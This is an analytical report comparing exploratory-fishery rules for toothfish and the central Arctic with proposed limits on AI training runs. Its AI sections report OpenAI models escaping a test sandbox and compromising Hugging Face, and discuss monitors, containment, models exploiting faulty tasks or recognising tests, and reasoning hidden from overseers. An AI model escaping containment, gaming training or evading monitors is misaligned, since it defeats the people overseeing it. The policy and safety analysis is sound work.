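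Nearly all the toothfish were large adults, most were male, and many were thin. Fish caught between August and October had generally spawned already, while those caught in February and March were preparing to spawn. Fenaughty concludes that Antarctic toothfish spawn in the area, which is plausible, although the evidence is indirect. New Zealand's current programme may include net tows for toothfish eggs, which would test the idea more directly.

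Spawning grounds are valuable to science but risky places to fish, because the adults gather in small areas where crews can catch many of them quickly. These fish may also belong to the same stock as those in CCAMLR's waters, where one toothfish that the crew recaptured had been tagged 15 years earlier. If so, scientists have to count both organisations' catches against the stock, and neither organisation can protect it alone.

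By the end of 2023 the programme had recaptured 12 tagged fish, some of them soon after release. Fenaughty accepts that this is too few to show how fast the fish move or where the stock ends. It is also a weak basis for estimating the stock's size. The fishery has provided useful biological information while killing few fish, but it still seems far from meeting SPRFMO's condition that scientists can estimate a potential yield.

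New Zealand moved to grounds further west in 2025. SPRFMO's *Conservation and Management Measure for Exploratory Fishing for Toothfish* (2025) allows 290 tonnes a year there until the end of 2027. This annual limit is more than the roughly 265 tonnes the programme caught in all its seasons up to 2024. Each of the nine research blocks has a limit of 50 tonnes, so the overall limit would let vessels catch the full 50 tonnes in at most five of them.

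To spread the catch, vessels must set their hooks in clusters of up to 20,700, at least five nautical miles apart, and may fish each cluster only once a year. On ground as rich as the better of the first two research boxes, one cluster would catch about 50 tonnes and use up the limit for its block.

It is hard to see what information justified starting at 290 tonnes on untested grounds. SPRFMO's principle is that exploratory fisheries should not expand faster than the necessary information is gathered. But the Scientific Committee considered the proposal cautious, and nine blocks let effort be spread more widely than two boxes did. The limit has made no difference so far, because the first nine sets on the new grounds caught only about a tonne, mainly Patagonian toothfish.

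The 2025 measure has one safeguard that CCAMLR could copy. Read literally, it lets the Scientific Committee lower the catch limit through its advice, without a further decision by the Commission. Members' scientists would still have to agree on that advice, but a government could not block the cut at the Commission's meeting.

The ten-year deadline is harder to apply. New Zealand's vessels fished in nine of the ten years from 2016 to 2025. If all these grounds count as one fishery, 2026 could be its tenth year of fishing, yet the Commission has already approved fishing in 2027. Perhaps it treats the western grounds as a separate fishery or doesn't count the earliest years. SPRFMO's general measure doesn't define how large an area one fishery can cover. A government might therefore avoid the deadline by moving its vessels to new grounds.

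Under both SPRFMO measures, exploratory fishing sets no precedent for dividing the catch later, whereas Namibia promised its first company half of any future orange roughy limit. SPRFMO's rule stops a company from claiming a stock just by arriving first. But Fenaughty argues that companies will keep doing costly research only if the catch pays for the voyage or they have a realistic chance of fishing there later. If they can't count on future access, they have more reason to press for a large exploratory limit.

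### The test for damage to the seabed

A small catch limit can protect a fish stock, but even one trawl can damage deep-sea coral. UN General Assembly resolution 61/105 therefore calls on regional bodies to assess whether each bottom-fishing activity would significantly harm vulnerable marine ecosystems and, if it would, to manage the fishing to prevent the harm or refuse to authorise it. Resolution 64/72 also calls on them to implement FAO's 2009 guidelines for deep-sea fisheries and to define which species, and how much of them in a catch, indicate that a vessel has encountered such an ecosystem. In SPRFMO, a government that proposes exploratory bottom fishing must submit an impact assessment, and the Scientific Committee then advises on it. New Zealand's longliners had to pass this test as well as the one for the fish stock, and their current plan requires them to fish in water at least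 600 metres deep to protect seabed life.

Once fishing begins, crews can easily underestimate the damage. SPRFMO's move-on rule requires a trawler to leave an area after bringing up more than a certain weight of coral. In a statement on Scoop (2020), campaigners said that the threshold for stony corals had been 250 kg, but that 250 kg in the net could mean up to 85 tonnes destroyed on the seabed. In that worst case, the net would bring up only 0.3% of the coral it destroyed, so a vessel that obeyed the rule would still leave too late.

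New Zealand has been less cautious about its existing trawl fishery than about its new longline fishery. When SPRFMO members discussed tighter protection in 2025, New Zealand was the only country whose vessels had recently bottom trawled in SPRFMO's waters. It resisted the measure, and two other countries reluctantly put it off for a year, according to Mongabay's *New Zealand blocks tighter trawling rules at South Pacific fisheries meeting* (2025). Governments probably find it easier to accept strict rules before their companies depend on a fishery.

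### The Arctic agreement

The high seas of the central Arctic Ocean cover about 2.8 million square kilometres, roughly the area of the Mediterranean. Ice used to cover the whole area all year, but part of it is now open water for some of the year. Nobody has fished there commercially.

In Greenland on 3 October 2018, the coastal states and the main outside fishing powers signed an agreement on these waters. According to Arctic Portal's *Agreement to Prevent Unregulated High Seas Fisheries in the Central Arctic Ocean*, it came into force on 25 June 2021 for up to 16 years, with extensions of five years each. The parties are Canada, China, Denmark (for Greenland and the Faroe Islands), the European Union, Iceland, Japan, Norway, Russia, South Korea and the United States. During this time, they may not authorise their vessels to fish commercially in the area unless certain conditions are met.

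Those conditions concern who manages the fishing. According to the European Union's summary, *Agreement to prevent unregulated high seas fisheries in the Central Arctic Ocean* (2021), vessels may fish only under the measures of a regional fisheries body or interim measures that the parties set. The parties want adequate scientific information before they allow fishing and, as with Article 6(6), have to judge for themselves how much is adequate.

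The agreement also binds only its parties. The United Kingdom, for example, attended the 2025 conference as an observer, and the parties were still discussing a Canadian proposal on how other states could join.

A joint research programme is supposed to supply the missing information. The Arctic Institute's *Charting New Waters* (2025) describes two phases. In the first, which should take two or three years, scientists map the present state of the ecosystem. In the second, they monitor changes in its productivity and in the distribution of species. In June 2024 the parties adopted a plan for carrying out the programme, according to The Maritime Executive's *Nations Push Back the Timeline for Arctic Fishing Rules*.

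The work has been slow. CAOFA's *Fourth Meeting of the Conference of the Parties* (2025), the report of the parties' meeting in Tromsø, shows that scientists were still developing standard methods for collecting data and had yet to list the analyses they needed for reliable advice. The chair of the scientific group told governments that the group's success depended heavily on the resources they provided. The group was also working on procedures for combining its data with the knowledge of Inuit communities.

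### Rules for exploratory fishing in the Arctic

The ban on commercial fishing does not rule out exploratory fishing. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Agreement to prevent unregulated high seas fisheries in the central Arctic Ocean*, the treaty defines exploratory fishing as fishing to assess the "sustainability and feasibility" of future commercial fisheries by contributing scientific data. Whether a voyage qualifies therefore depends on its purpose. Under its current plan, New Zealand may combine exploratory toothfish voyages with routine fishing trips, and the companies rely on the catch to cover some of their costs. It isn't clear whether such a voyage would count as exploratory or commercial in the Arctic.

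The parties had three years from the agreement's entry into force to adopt rules for exploratory fishing. They missed the deadline of 25 June 2024 and failed again in Tromsø a year later. The Tromsø draft still contained many bracketed passages, which mark wording that negotiators have not settled. They disagreed or had yet to decide on these matters:

- how the parties would review, comment on and approve a fishing plan
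- what a vessel must do when it encounters a vulnerable ecosystem, and how much coral or other evidence counts as an encounter
- how states would monitor vessels and inspect them at sea
- what vessels and governments must report

The negotiators met again in Tokyo in February 2026 (Inuit Circumpolar Council, 2026). Shortly before the next conference, in Brussels that June, the parties had still not agreed on the conditions, according to WWF-Canada's *A milestone for the Central Arctic Ocean*. The rules were by then about two years late, and it is unclear whether the Brussels conference settled them.

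Nobody appears to have applied to fish, and WWF Global Arctic Programme's *Fishing in the Central Arctic Ocean must wait* reported in 2024 that there was "no imminent interest". The delay has probably done little harm so far, because vessels stay out while the parties negotiate. But part of the area also falls under the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, another regional body, and in 2025 the parties still needed to agree with it on which measures would apply there.

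### Starting small or waiting

The strongest reason to start with a small fishery is that scientists can learn some things about a stock only when fishing reduces it. In the Schaefer model, an unfished stock has almost no yearly surplus, whether or not the species is productive. Scientists can estimate the stock's size from a survey before fishing begins, but they can't observe how quickly it would grow back after losing half its fish. They can estimate this indirectly from the ages at which fish grow, breed and die, though with more uncertainty.

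Fishing may also find fish that surveys miss. Suppose the fish gather in 1% of an area. A survey of 100 randomly chosen stations has a 37% chance of missing all the fish (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a survey of 300 has a 5% chance. Skippers can instead search with echo sounders and return to any promising ground. Fenaughty argues that structured fishing may be the only practical way to study toothfish at such depths and seasons. Research voyages there are difficult, as he says, but New Zealand's survey of young toothfish on the Ross Sea shelf shows that governments can run surveys in very remote waters.

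Starting small also lets companies pay for part of the research. In the central Arctic, governments have to pay for nearly all of it, and the scientific group's requests for more support suggest that they are not paying enough.

One reason to delay fishing is that scientists can observe an unfished stock and its predators only before fishing begins. If the fleet comes first, they have to reconstruct the original stock from catch records, which led Namibia's scientists to overestimate their orange roughy stock by a factor of four. A survey before any fishing might have shown much sooner that this estimate was too high, though it would not have shown how fast the fish could replace themselves.

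Waiting also makes sense where even a small fishery could do lasting damage. Taking 29 tonnes of toothfish from a large stock does it little harm, but a few trawls can destroy corals that take a very long time to grow back. Limiting the number of trawls reduces the damage but doesn't make it reversible. The central Arctic may have other vulnerable habitats that scientists have not yet described, including some linked to sea ice.

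In the Arctic, scientists first need to know which fish live there and whether commercial species are moving north as the water warms. Scott Highleyman of the Ocean Conservancy, who served on the American delegation, said in TRT World's *US, Russia and other powers agree to restrict fishing in Arctic seas* that scientists knew little about either. Surveys can answer much of this with a very small catch, and can also supply ages, diets and a first estimate of abundance. A common objection to a ban is that it stops data collection from the fishery itself, as happened when orange roughy fisheries closed. In the Arctic, this would mainly delay learning how the stock responds to fishing, which can be left to a later exploratory phase.

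The reply works only if somebody carries out the surveys. A ban without research would protect the fish but leave governments no better prepared to manage fishing in 2037 than they were in 2021. The Arctic parties have committed to a joint research programme and regular reviews, which is better than a simple closure, but they still have to send ships to do the surveys.

Countries can also agree on a ban more easily before anyone has invested in a fishery. In the Bering Sea, fleets overfished pollock in an area of high seas called the Donut Hole. Six countries signed an agreement in 1994 to stop, but the stock had already collapsed, and the fishery never recovered. The Arctic parties acted before any fleet existed to oppose them. Calderwood and Ulmer (2023), in *The Central Arctic Ocean fisheries moratorium*, call the result a rare example of the precautionary principle in fisheries management.

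The parties to the Arctic agreement gave up very little, though. In the treaty's preamble, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they said that commercial fishing was unlikely to become viable in the near future. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that governments would ban a fishery their companies were ready to start. New Zealand's companies had a suitable vessel and wanted to catch toothfish, so a ban in the South Pacific would have been harder to negotiate. A limit of 30 tonnes gave them some income and was small enough for other members to accept.

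Governments can combine the two approaches by surveying first and then allowing limited fishing to answer the questions that remain. The Arctic agreement permits this order, and the American diplomat who chaired the negotiations writes in *This Arctic fishing treaty has kept Russia, China and the US working* (ArcticToday, 2026) that the parties envisage only "very limited" exploratory fisheries. The parties would do well to finish the rules before a survey finds a valuable stock, because once companies know there are fish to catch, their governments will have more reason to argue over the limits.

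## Existing and proposed limits on AI training

The parties to the Arctic agreement may not open a commercial fishery until they have measures for managing it. By contrast, laws in the European Union, California and New York require AI developers to notify regulators or publish documents, but do not require approval before a training run.

The firmest limits on training so far have come from OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT. In August 2026 it held back its largest planned training run of one kind, and it later said that developers should have to document a run's safety before continuing it. Some researchers have proposed international agreements that would take the decision to proceed away from developers.

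### Notice and publication under current law

Most laws on advanced AI apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) treats training compute as a first filter for models that may be dangerous. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries "systemic risk", meaning that it could do serious harm across society.

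The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or learning that it will. Companies budget the compute for a large run in advance, so the notice can be due before training begins, but the developer does not have to wait for permission to train. The developer must also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft, report serious incidents and publish a summary of the training data. The EU AI Act requires no routine outside audit, although the Commission can have a model evaluated and can restrict its sale.

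California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model when they release it. They must also notify the state of serious safety incidents and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar publication duties and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither state requires approval before training, and California does not require an outside audit.

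American law has come closer to regulating training runs themselves. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, including planned ones, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers, before they began training, to have a safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. The governor vetoed it in 2024.

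Current laws have little effect on a model still in training, as OpenAI's compliance document shows. OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. The framework's risk assessments apply to models the company has released. For models in internal use, they apply only in some cases, to assess the risk that a model might get around human oversight. The main checks on training are in a separate company policy, the Preparedness Framework, which goes beyond what the law requires.

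A compute threshold also does not depend on how a developer trains its model. OpenAI's Astra, released in September 2026, uses a new and more efficient design. In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, Kahn (2026) reports that some safety experts fear it will bring closer the time when people can no longer monitor the reasoning of AI agents. A company could test such a design in a training run below both the European and Californian thresholds.

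### OpenAI's hold on its largest run

The run that OpenAI held back used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and software adjusts the model to make successful behaviour more likely.

Two events led to the hold. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models escaped the isolated environment meant to contain them during a test and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes this as one of a string of incidents across the industry. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, although Astra was not involved in the July break-in. Its Preparedness Framework therefore required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. A White House official said that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily, according to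 Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold while smaller runs continued. OpenAI said it would use the smaller runs and evaluations to study how the models behaved and to check its safeguards. This is similar to an exploratory fishery, which starts with a small catch.

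Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also wanted "more evidence of alignment before proceeding". Alignment here means that a model does what its developer intends and avoids harmful or unauthorised actions. The phrase leaves open how much evidence would be enough.

As new safeguards, OpenAI isolated untrusted code more strictly, tightened network restrictions and extended its monitoring. Software now inspects a model's internal activity at every token (roughly a word or part of a word) and passes possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing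 cost of the activity it covers.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, ten days after the announcement, once it had put new safety and security requirements in place. It kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. The company wrote the requirements itself and made its own decision that it had met them. Its account of the restart covers the security of the training environment more than the models' alignment. This is understandable because engineers can test whether a sandbox keeps a model off the internet more easily than they can test what the model would do if it got out. However, OpenAI had said it wanted evidence of alignment, which a secure sandbox does not provide.

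OpenAI's hold shows that a developer can stop a very large run at short notice and use smaller ones to learn more. It is weaker evidence that companies will do this regularly, because OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing failure and its main competitors didn't join the hold. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for such a pause.

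### Safety cases before training

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed a more permanent check. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that "structured safety documentation should be required" before a developer continues any reinforcement-learning run on its most advanced models. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that engineers make for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that is hard to predict.

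The guidelines ask for evidence on three parts of the process, according to a Chinese news report by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*:

- **Alignment training.** Staff and automated tools check the training data and repair faulty tasks that a model could exploit to get a high score without doing the work. The developer also tracks whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour during them.
- **Containment.** Security teams keep attacking the sandbox and the systems around it to find weaknesses, and the developer stores tamper-proof records of what the models do.
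- **Monitoring.** The monitors must catch known kinds of misbehaviour reliably. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

Someone from another team then writes a dissent, setting out any flaws they find in the argument and a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must be ready to pause all the affected runs at once.

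The dissent and the vetoes improve on the August hold, but the people making the judgments still work for the company. Internal oversight bodies can read the safety case, and auditors should get enough access to check it. A veto is less useful when its holder has a lot to lose by using it, as a head of research does when their team has spent months preparing a run. OpenAI tries to offset this by holding senior leaders accountable for safety in their performance reviews.

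Safety engineers have a broader criticism of how AI developers use safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) find that most such work assesses whether a finished model is safe to release. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not just because it did not crash in tests. Developers who look for faults only at the end risk "paper safety", in which the safety case merely approves a decision already made. The paper suggests that managers should consider the possible harms of a new architecture, such as one that performs better but hides more of its reasoning, before building it. The experts who criticised Astra's design had a similar worry.

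OpenAI's guidelines address part of this criticism because they apply during training. But a case for one reinforcement-learning run may come after the company has chosen the architecture and trained the underlying model. Feakins and colleagues object to splitting the argument by stage, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at the next.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again in late September, and it is unclear whether that pause has ended. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and release, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. Because OpenAI can't yet rely on alignment, it believes frontier training should take place without live internet access. It tests the system by having teams of its strongest models try to break out.

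The November document is less definite about who checks the decisions, which "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group and overseen by a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation. If "may" means these reviews are optional, the process is weaker than one that requires both bodies to approve every training run.

OpenAI has also proposed rules for the whole industry, because a company that holds back alone can fall behind its rivals. An AI-assisted news summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), describes a post by OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. They want limits on how far AI systems can exceed human abilities. Developers could go beyond a limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate, and the limits would rise as confidence in safety grew. The first check would measure how well people can monitor a model,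 but the proposal does not set the threshold or specify what a developer must do to pass.

### A draft agreement to stop large runs

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a much stricter proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The agreement would stop companies from building AI that is far better than people at all mental tasks until they can do so safely. Scher and colleagues think such a system could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead it, and other states would join.

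| Training compute (FLOP) | Rule under the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval before training, monitoring during it |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited, with possible exceptions |

A developer wanting to train a model in the middle band would first have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. They would check that the run used only techniques on an approved list, so a new training method would need clearance even in a modest run. A technical body could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also authorise exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, including some runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

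Further training above 10²³ FLOP would be illegal for models that existed before the agreement. Otherwise a developer could keep improving a large model already in circulation.

To enforce these limits, states would move any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into monitored facilities. The time a run takes is

t = F / (n × r × u)

where F is the compute, n the number of chips, r the operations each chip can perform per second, and u the share of that capacity the run uses. With 16 chips, about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and half the capacity in use, 10²² FLOP takes about a week and 10²⁴ about two years. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore reach the level at which approval starts, but would find it impractical to reach the prohibited one.

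The ban would begin at a tenth of the compute at which the EU requires notice and a hundredth of California's threshold. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the ban's threshold. Scher and colleagues defend the low limit by arguing that nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model and that setting the limit too high could be catastrophic. They also cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set limits low enough that navies had to scrap existing ships. Their argument supports a margin of safety, but it doesn't show that the margin has to be this large. The draft allows the parties to choose other figures.

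The most controversial part of the proposal is its restriction on research. States would prohibit or control work that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on more efficient AI chips. They would verify compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, placing auditors in some organisations and protecting whistleblowers. The proposal calls restrictions on research "normally a bad idea", but defends these because better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match one of 10²⁶ FLOP today, so a limit on compute alone would allow more capable AI every year.

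This reply shows why a permanent compute limit needs some control over methods, but it doesn't show that such control would work. Large training runs need buildings full of chips, but a few people with ordinary computers can develop a new approach. The draft acknowledges that such small efforts would be hard to detect.

Critics could also say that the agreement gives governments dangerous powers to track chips, monitor training and watch researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligent system. They suggest narrow legal powers and multilateral controls to prevent abuse. Their reply is less convincing to people who think superintelligence is unlikely in the near future, because for them the surveillance would be an immediate harm with little benefit.

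The proposal argues against waiting to stop until the danger is clearer, as some people would prefer, because developers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as further training, which is much more intrusive. This is a good reason to act before the evidence is complete. It is less clear that states could agree to do so, and the proposal acknowledges that the political will does not exist yet. It suggests starting with information sharing between the United States and China and building up to the full agreement.

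Others hope that AI itself could soon do the research needed to make advanced AI safe, so that a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues think early systems may not be capable or trustworthy enough to do this research. They want the agreement to have no end date, though governments could lift it if safety research went well.

### A treaty that allows training to continue

In 2025, Scholefield and colleagues proposed a conditional AI safety treaty that would let large training runs go ahead under supervision. It would set a compute threshold and require audits of every model above it. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would examine each model at intervals during training and could look at its inner workings. If they found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to ensure that the developer paused.

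Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management, as they do in other dangerous industries. Companies that rent out computing power would have to check who their customers are and report how much those customers use.

The paper leaves the threshold to the safety institutes because further research should inform the number and the institutes can revise it as algorithms improve. This leaves a large question open, since the earlier proposals the paper reviews range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference.

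A serious objection is that the audits may not be able to establish what the treaty requires them to establish. The results of an evaluation can change with the wording of a prompt, and testers cannot anticipate every way a model might cause harm. The British safety institute has said that evaluations can't certify a system as safe. A model that does poorly on a test of dangerous abilities is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well is not necessarily dangerous. For instance, a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon.

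Scholefield and colleagues accept most of this. They reply that security and management audits are well established elsewhere and could start soon, while scientists improve model tests. The institutes could also ask for a safety case, which can combine many kinds of evidence. This makes the treaty easier to introduce, but it doesn't help an institute decide about a particular model when the tests are inconclusive.

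The proposal's wording makes that situation harder. One sentence says that the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. The next requires a pause if the institutes determine that the model does pose such a risk, which puts the burden on them. If an institute can't tell either way, the first sentence suggests that training should stop, and the second that it may continue. The drafters of a treaty would have to choose one of these rules, because institutes will probably be unable to tell in most cases.

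Some researchers doubt that states will agree on a treaty soon, given the rivalry between the United States and China. They recommend voluntary standards instead. Scholefield and colleagues concede that governments and the public may respond only after concrete harm. They propose compulsory reporting of AI incidents so that people learn about the risks earlier.

### How a limit should end

A state that agrees to limit AI training will want to know when it can resume. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions, including a multi-year record of solving alignment problems and expert consensus that the methods work, but they leave the details open. Finke (2026) studies this question directly in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assuming that the NATO members and China have agreed on a cap on training compute, which they can raise in steps.

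He first looked at how existing treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer come to an end. None of them sets criteria for ending the treaty entirely. Several have a fixed term, and most let a state withdraw, often only after "extraordinary events". They cover what happens if a state wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose, but not how the parties would know it had succeeded. The survey didn't include fisheries agreements, and most of the treaties it covered were meant to restrain weapons or pollution indefinitely. The survey shows that negotiators have few models to copy, but not that exit criteria are impossible.

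Finke proposes four tests for a condition that would relax the cap:

- **Accuracy:** the condition is met only when the risks really have fallen, even if companies try to satisfy it without making AI safer.
- **Verifiability:** everyone can tell whether it has been met.
- **Preservation of sovereignty:** a state that changes its mind about the risks has a plausible way out.
- **Precedent:** similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

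He ranks accuracy highest, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, and rates seven kinds of condition.

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| None stated | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
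| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Conditions to be set later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

Preparedness covers safety research and society's ability to cope with the effects of AI. It is the only condition that he rates high for accuracy, but it is difficult to turn into a clear test. In one experiment he describes, paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that had used the first result as its condition would have relaxed the cap too early.

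An absence of incidents has a similar weakness. Under a cap, it would cover only models within the cap, so it would be weak evidence about the larger models that developers wanted to train next. Finke makes this point himself, so the medium rating he gives for accuracy seems generous.

He recommends that the limit apply for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions, which must cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the parties can't agree on the organisation's proposal after five years, they may extend the agreement for two more years or end it. Until then, a state could withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

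One objection to Finke's plan is that it postpones the hardest decision. He replies that nobody can yet specify an adequate level of preparedness, and that time under the cap would show how safety research progresses. He compares the plan with the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose parties committed to research first and agreed on restrictions later. His plan would impose restrictions while the research continues, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer was thinning.

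A more serious problem is that the limit could lapse if the parties reach no agreement, as CCAMLR's regional krill limits did in 2024. The agreement is supposed to end after five years and an extension needs consent, so a state that wanted to resume training could apparently just refuse. Finke requires agreement to prevent conditions that are too lax or too strict, and suggests that a smaller group of signatories could decide if unanimity seems unlikely. But developers who expected the agreement to lapse could also spend the five years preparing for much larger runs, a danger he recognises when discussing fixed time limits.

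Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, a disagreement would leave the limit in place. The agreement has no end date, and the United States and China would both have to approve any lasting change to the thresholds, so the more cautious of the two could block a looser limit. This is safer if advanced AI is as dangerous as Scher and colleagues believe, but it may also deter a doubtful government from signing.

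The two proposals differ in the same way on withdrawal. Finke bases his four months on the shortest time in which a large AI data centre has been built so far, so that signatories would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. If no such country existed, he would not include a withdrawal clause. Scher and colleagues require twelve months' notice, during which the departing state would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. If it later tried to build superintelligence, other states could still act against it, using force as a last resort. Such terms would deter a state from leaving, but a government powerful enough to ignore them could keep its chips, and the other parties would have to decide whether to use force against it.

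## Applying the exploratory-fishery rules to new AI training methods and scales

None of these laws or proposals sets the size of a training run by how much regulators need to learn from it, which is how CCAMLR sets the catch limit for an exploratory fishery. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two fields, so the one that follows is original, and its sources cover only parts of it.

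### A model that reasons out of sight

Most advanced models work through hard problems in a chain of thought, a series of notes they write in ordinary language before answering. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that developers read these notes to catch models that try to deceive them, though the notes do not fully record what happens inside the model.

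Suppose a developer wants a model to reason without written notes. At each step, the model would feed its hidden state, a list of thousands of numbers, straight back in as the next input instead of first turning it into a word. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) studies such models and points out that their hidden states have "no inherent textual interpretation". Skipping the words makes the models more efficient, but nobody can simply read their reasoning.

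The developer has tried the method in small experiments. It asks to start at 10²³ FLOP and hopes to reach 10²⁶, the threshold in California's law. If the regulator had adopted CCAMLR's rules, they would apply roughly as follows. The first rule comes from measure 21-01 and the rest from 21-02.

| CCAMLR's rule | Duty in the AI case |
|---|---|
| A fishery is new until members submit data on that species, method and area | The method is new until the developer submits test data on it, however much regulators know about models that reason in text |
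| Notice and an operations plan | Before training, the developer describes the model's design, the training data, the highest compute it wants and the results so far. It also lists the safeguards that rely on readable reasoning |
| Only the gear in the plan | The developer uses only the method in the plan, unless scientists approve a change for research |
| Data collection plan | Independent scientists decide which tests the developer must run, on which models, and when it must report |
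| Precautionary catch limit | A compute cap not substantially above what the tests need |
| An observer on every vessel | Resident evaluators wherever the developer trains or tests the model |
| No fishing while data are missing | No more training with this method until the data arrive and scientists can review them |
| No access for vessels listed for illegal fishing | No access for a developer that has broken an earlier cap |
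| Exploratory status until scientists can estimate the yield, review the effects on other species and advise on catches | Exploratory status until scientists can estimate what larger models of this kind could do, review their effects on people and other systems, and advise on a safe size |

The data collection plan would focus on whether anyone can tell what the model is reasoning about. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes several ways to do this, including training a probe, a simple program that classifies the model's hidden states, and trying to translate those states into words. In one experiment it cites, a probe detected bad reasoning in a model with a planted fault, even when the model's answers looked harmless.

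Evaluators could repeat this with many planted faults. If a probe misses a share p of such faults, its chance of catching all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so a probe that catches all 300 planted faults probably misses no more than 1%. This result covers only the kinds of fault that evaluators thought to plant. The plan should also require a conventional model trained on the same data with the same compute for comparison. Otherwise scientists couldn't tell whether a difference came from the method or from something else. Russia makes the same complaint about mixed fishing gear off East Antarctica.

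The review of effects on "dependent and related species" is harder to apply to AI. The nearest equivalent is anything outside the training run that the model could affect, such as a company whose network it could break into. Under Measure 21-02, scientists also evaluate how long such effects take to appear. Some faults would show up in the first week of tests, and others only after many people had used the model for months. A regulator that allowed no release would never see the slower faults. A monitored release to a few users would be the closest equivalent to light fishing.

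### How much compute the tests need

In the squid example, the number of hauls scientists needed determined the catch. Most tests of an AI model take place after training and use no training compute, so scientists mainly need enough models to test.

Suppose they want to see how well the probe works as models grow. They ask for five sizes, each with three times the compute of the one below, and for three models of each size, because chance affects how a model turns out. If the largest model takes F, the total is

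3F × (1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + 1/81) ≈ 4.5F

With F at 10²³ FLOP, the tests need about 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP in total. The regulator has to cap each run as well as the total. A catch limit can be a single total because the stock loses the same weight of fish whichever vessel takes them. But if the regulator capped only total compute, the developer could use all of it on one model 4.5 times the planned size. Scientists would then learn nothing about the trend, and that model would probably be the riskiest one the cap allowed.

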